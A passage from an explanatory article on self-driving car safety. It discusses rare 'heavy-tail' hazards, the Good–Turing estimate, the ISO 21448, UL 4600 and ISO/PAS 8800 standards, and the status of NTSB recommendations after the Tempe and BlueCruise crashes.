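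The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but developers keep updating their software. Waymo combines miles from different versions because splitting them would leave too few for reliable statistics. Combining them is a reasonable way to measure the service's past effect on safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the latest version.

Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, has argued that rare events also limit how much developers can improve a system by fixing the problems they find. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he distinguishes between cases where a few kinds of surprise cause most of the trouble and cases where the trouble comes from a huge number of kinds, each extremely rare. Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail.

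An illustrative calculation shows why it matters. Suppose there are a million kinds of surprise and a car meets each kind once in 100 billion miles. Together they occur

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 1 time in 100,000 miles

If engineers fix ten of the million kinds of surprise, the car meets a surprise every 100,001 miles instead of every 100,000. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week would meet about 40 surprises a week, but any particular kind only once in about 480 years. If those ten kinds had caused 90 percent of the surprises, fixing them would have cut the rate by 90 percent.

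The usual reply is that a driving system doesn't need a separate fix for every kind of surprise. Class-agnostic obstacle detection covers many kinds at once, and a car can slow down when its software is unsure. If one general method handled 99 percent of the million kinds, surprises the car couldn't handle would drop to one in 10 million miles. There is some evidence that detectors generalize this way. When Ilyas and colleagues removed from the training data the foreign objects that also appeared in their tests, the detector did almost as well.

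Waymo's record also suggests that most surprises are survivable, if they are anywhere near as common as in the example. At one surprise every 100,000 miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 2,700 by June 2026. They had about 180 injury crashes in that time, including 88 front-to-rear collisions with other vehicles. Even if a surprise had caused every one of the 180 crashes, 93 percent of the surprises would have injured nobody.

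The reply is weakest when the software is confident but wrong, because the car then has no reason to slow down. The kinds of surprises that remain after a general fix may also share a trait that makes them hard to detect, such as being dark, flat or partly hidden, and so be dangerous more often than the average surprise. Neither side can settle the matter without knowing how often each kind of surprise occurs, and companies don't publish that data.

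Developers could use their own logs to estimate how likely the next surprise is to be of an entirely new kind. If a fleet records 200 surprises and 150 of them are of a kind that appears only once in the log, the chance is about 150 ÷ 200, or 75 percent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists also use to judge how many species a survey has missed. If only 10 of the 200 were one-offs, the chance would be about 5 percent, and fixing known problems would be a much better strategy. The result depends on how finely engineers divide surprises into kinds.

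### What the standards ask for

Three technical standards deal with hazards that a developer hasn't thought of. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers "the safety of the intended functionality". It applies when nothing has broken but the system is dangerous because its design or abilities are inadequate, as in the Tempe crash.

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. A man wheeling a rubbish bin across a road is an unknown scenario until someone at the company thinks of it or a test car encounters it. If tests then show that the software predicts the wrong path for him, the scenario is classed as known and hazardous, and the developer has to reduce the risk. The developer also has to provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low.

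UL 4600 comes from the American standards body UL, and Koopman led the drafting of its first edition in 2020. It requires a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, with evidence for each claim. It lists many hazards and mistakes for developers to consider, but sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrians. Under the standard, developers should also keep measuring performance after release and re-examine the argument when something unexpected happens on the road.

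ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the machine-learning parts of a vehicle, including how a developer tests a trained network and monitors it in use. It also covers the training data and its gaps, such as a dataset with hardly any wheelchair users. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

| Standard | Evidence it accepts on unknown hazards | Who checks it |
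|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of what could trigger a failure, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring after release | The developer, unless a customer or regulator wants an outside audit |
| UL 4600 | A safety case, with tests, analysis and measurements from the road | The developer and an independent assessor, who need not be a regulator |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Records of data, training and testing, and an argument that the remaining errors are tolerable | The developer, unless a customer or regulator wants an outside audit |

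All three accept an argument where proof is impossible, which is sensible because no test can cover a hazard that nobody has imagined. But much then depends on who reviews the argument. A developer relying on mileage alone would need 300 million miles without a dangerous misclassification to show with 95 percent confidence that one happens less than once in 100 million miles. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect dangerous misclassifications that don't cause a crash.

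Waymo also has a safety case, and says it uses this, not its crash comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

These standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract adopts them, and no US federal law in force in 2026 does. The federal braking rule, FMVSS 127, has no test for unfamiliar objects. In the European Union, by contrast, Regulation 2022/1426 requires an authority to assess the safety of a fully automated vehicle and audit the manufacturer's safety management before approving the vehicle type. A manufacturer can use ISO 21448 to support its application, but only the regulation's requirements are binding.

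### What became of the Tempe recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that regulators examine a developer's safety plans before it tests on public roads. The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its advice. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, its list of April 2026, shows the main recommendations to government still open more than six years after the NTSB made them.

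The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests a self-driving system, and that NHTSA judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The NTSB classes NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. The assessments are still voluntary, NHTSA doesn't evaluate them, and many contain little useful safety information. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. The NTSB is still waiting for the state's response. Some other states have introduced similar requirements, but many have not.

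According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board closed a related recommendation about other states in December 2020. In April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving division, the board closed a recommendation that the division finish setting up a safety management system.

These recommendations would require a company to explain how it plans to prevent a crash when pedestrian recognition fails, but none of them sets a particular standard for the recognition itself.

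In 2026, after the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver-assistance systems to record at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver and whether it or related functions had a fault. This minimum doesn't include the objects the software detected or how it classified them. A recorder that met only this minimum in San Antonio could have shown that BlueCruise was on, but not whether the software had detected the Honda.
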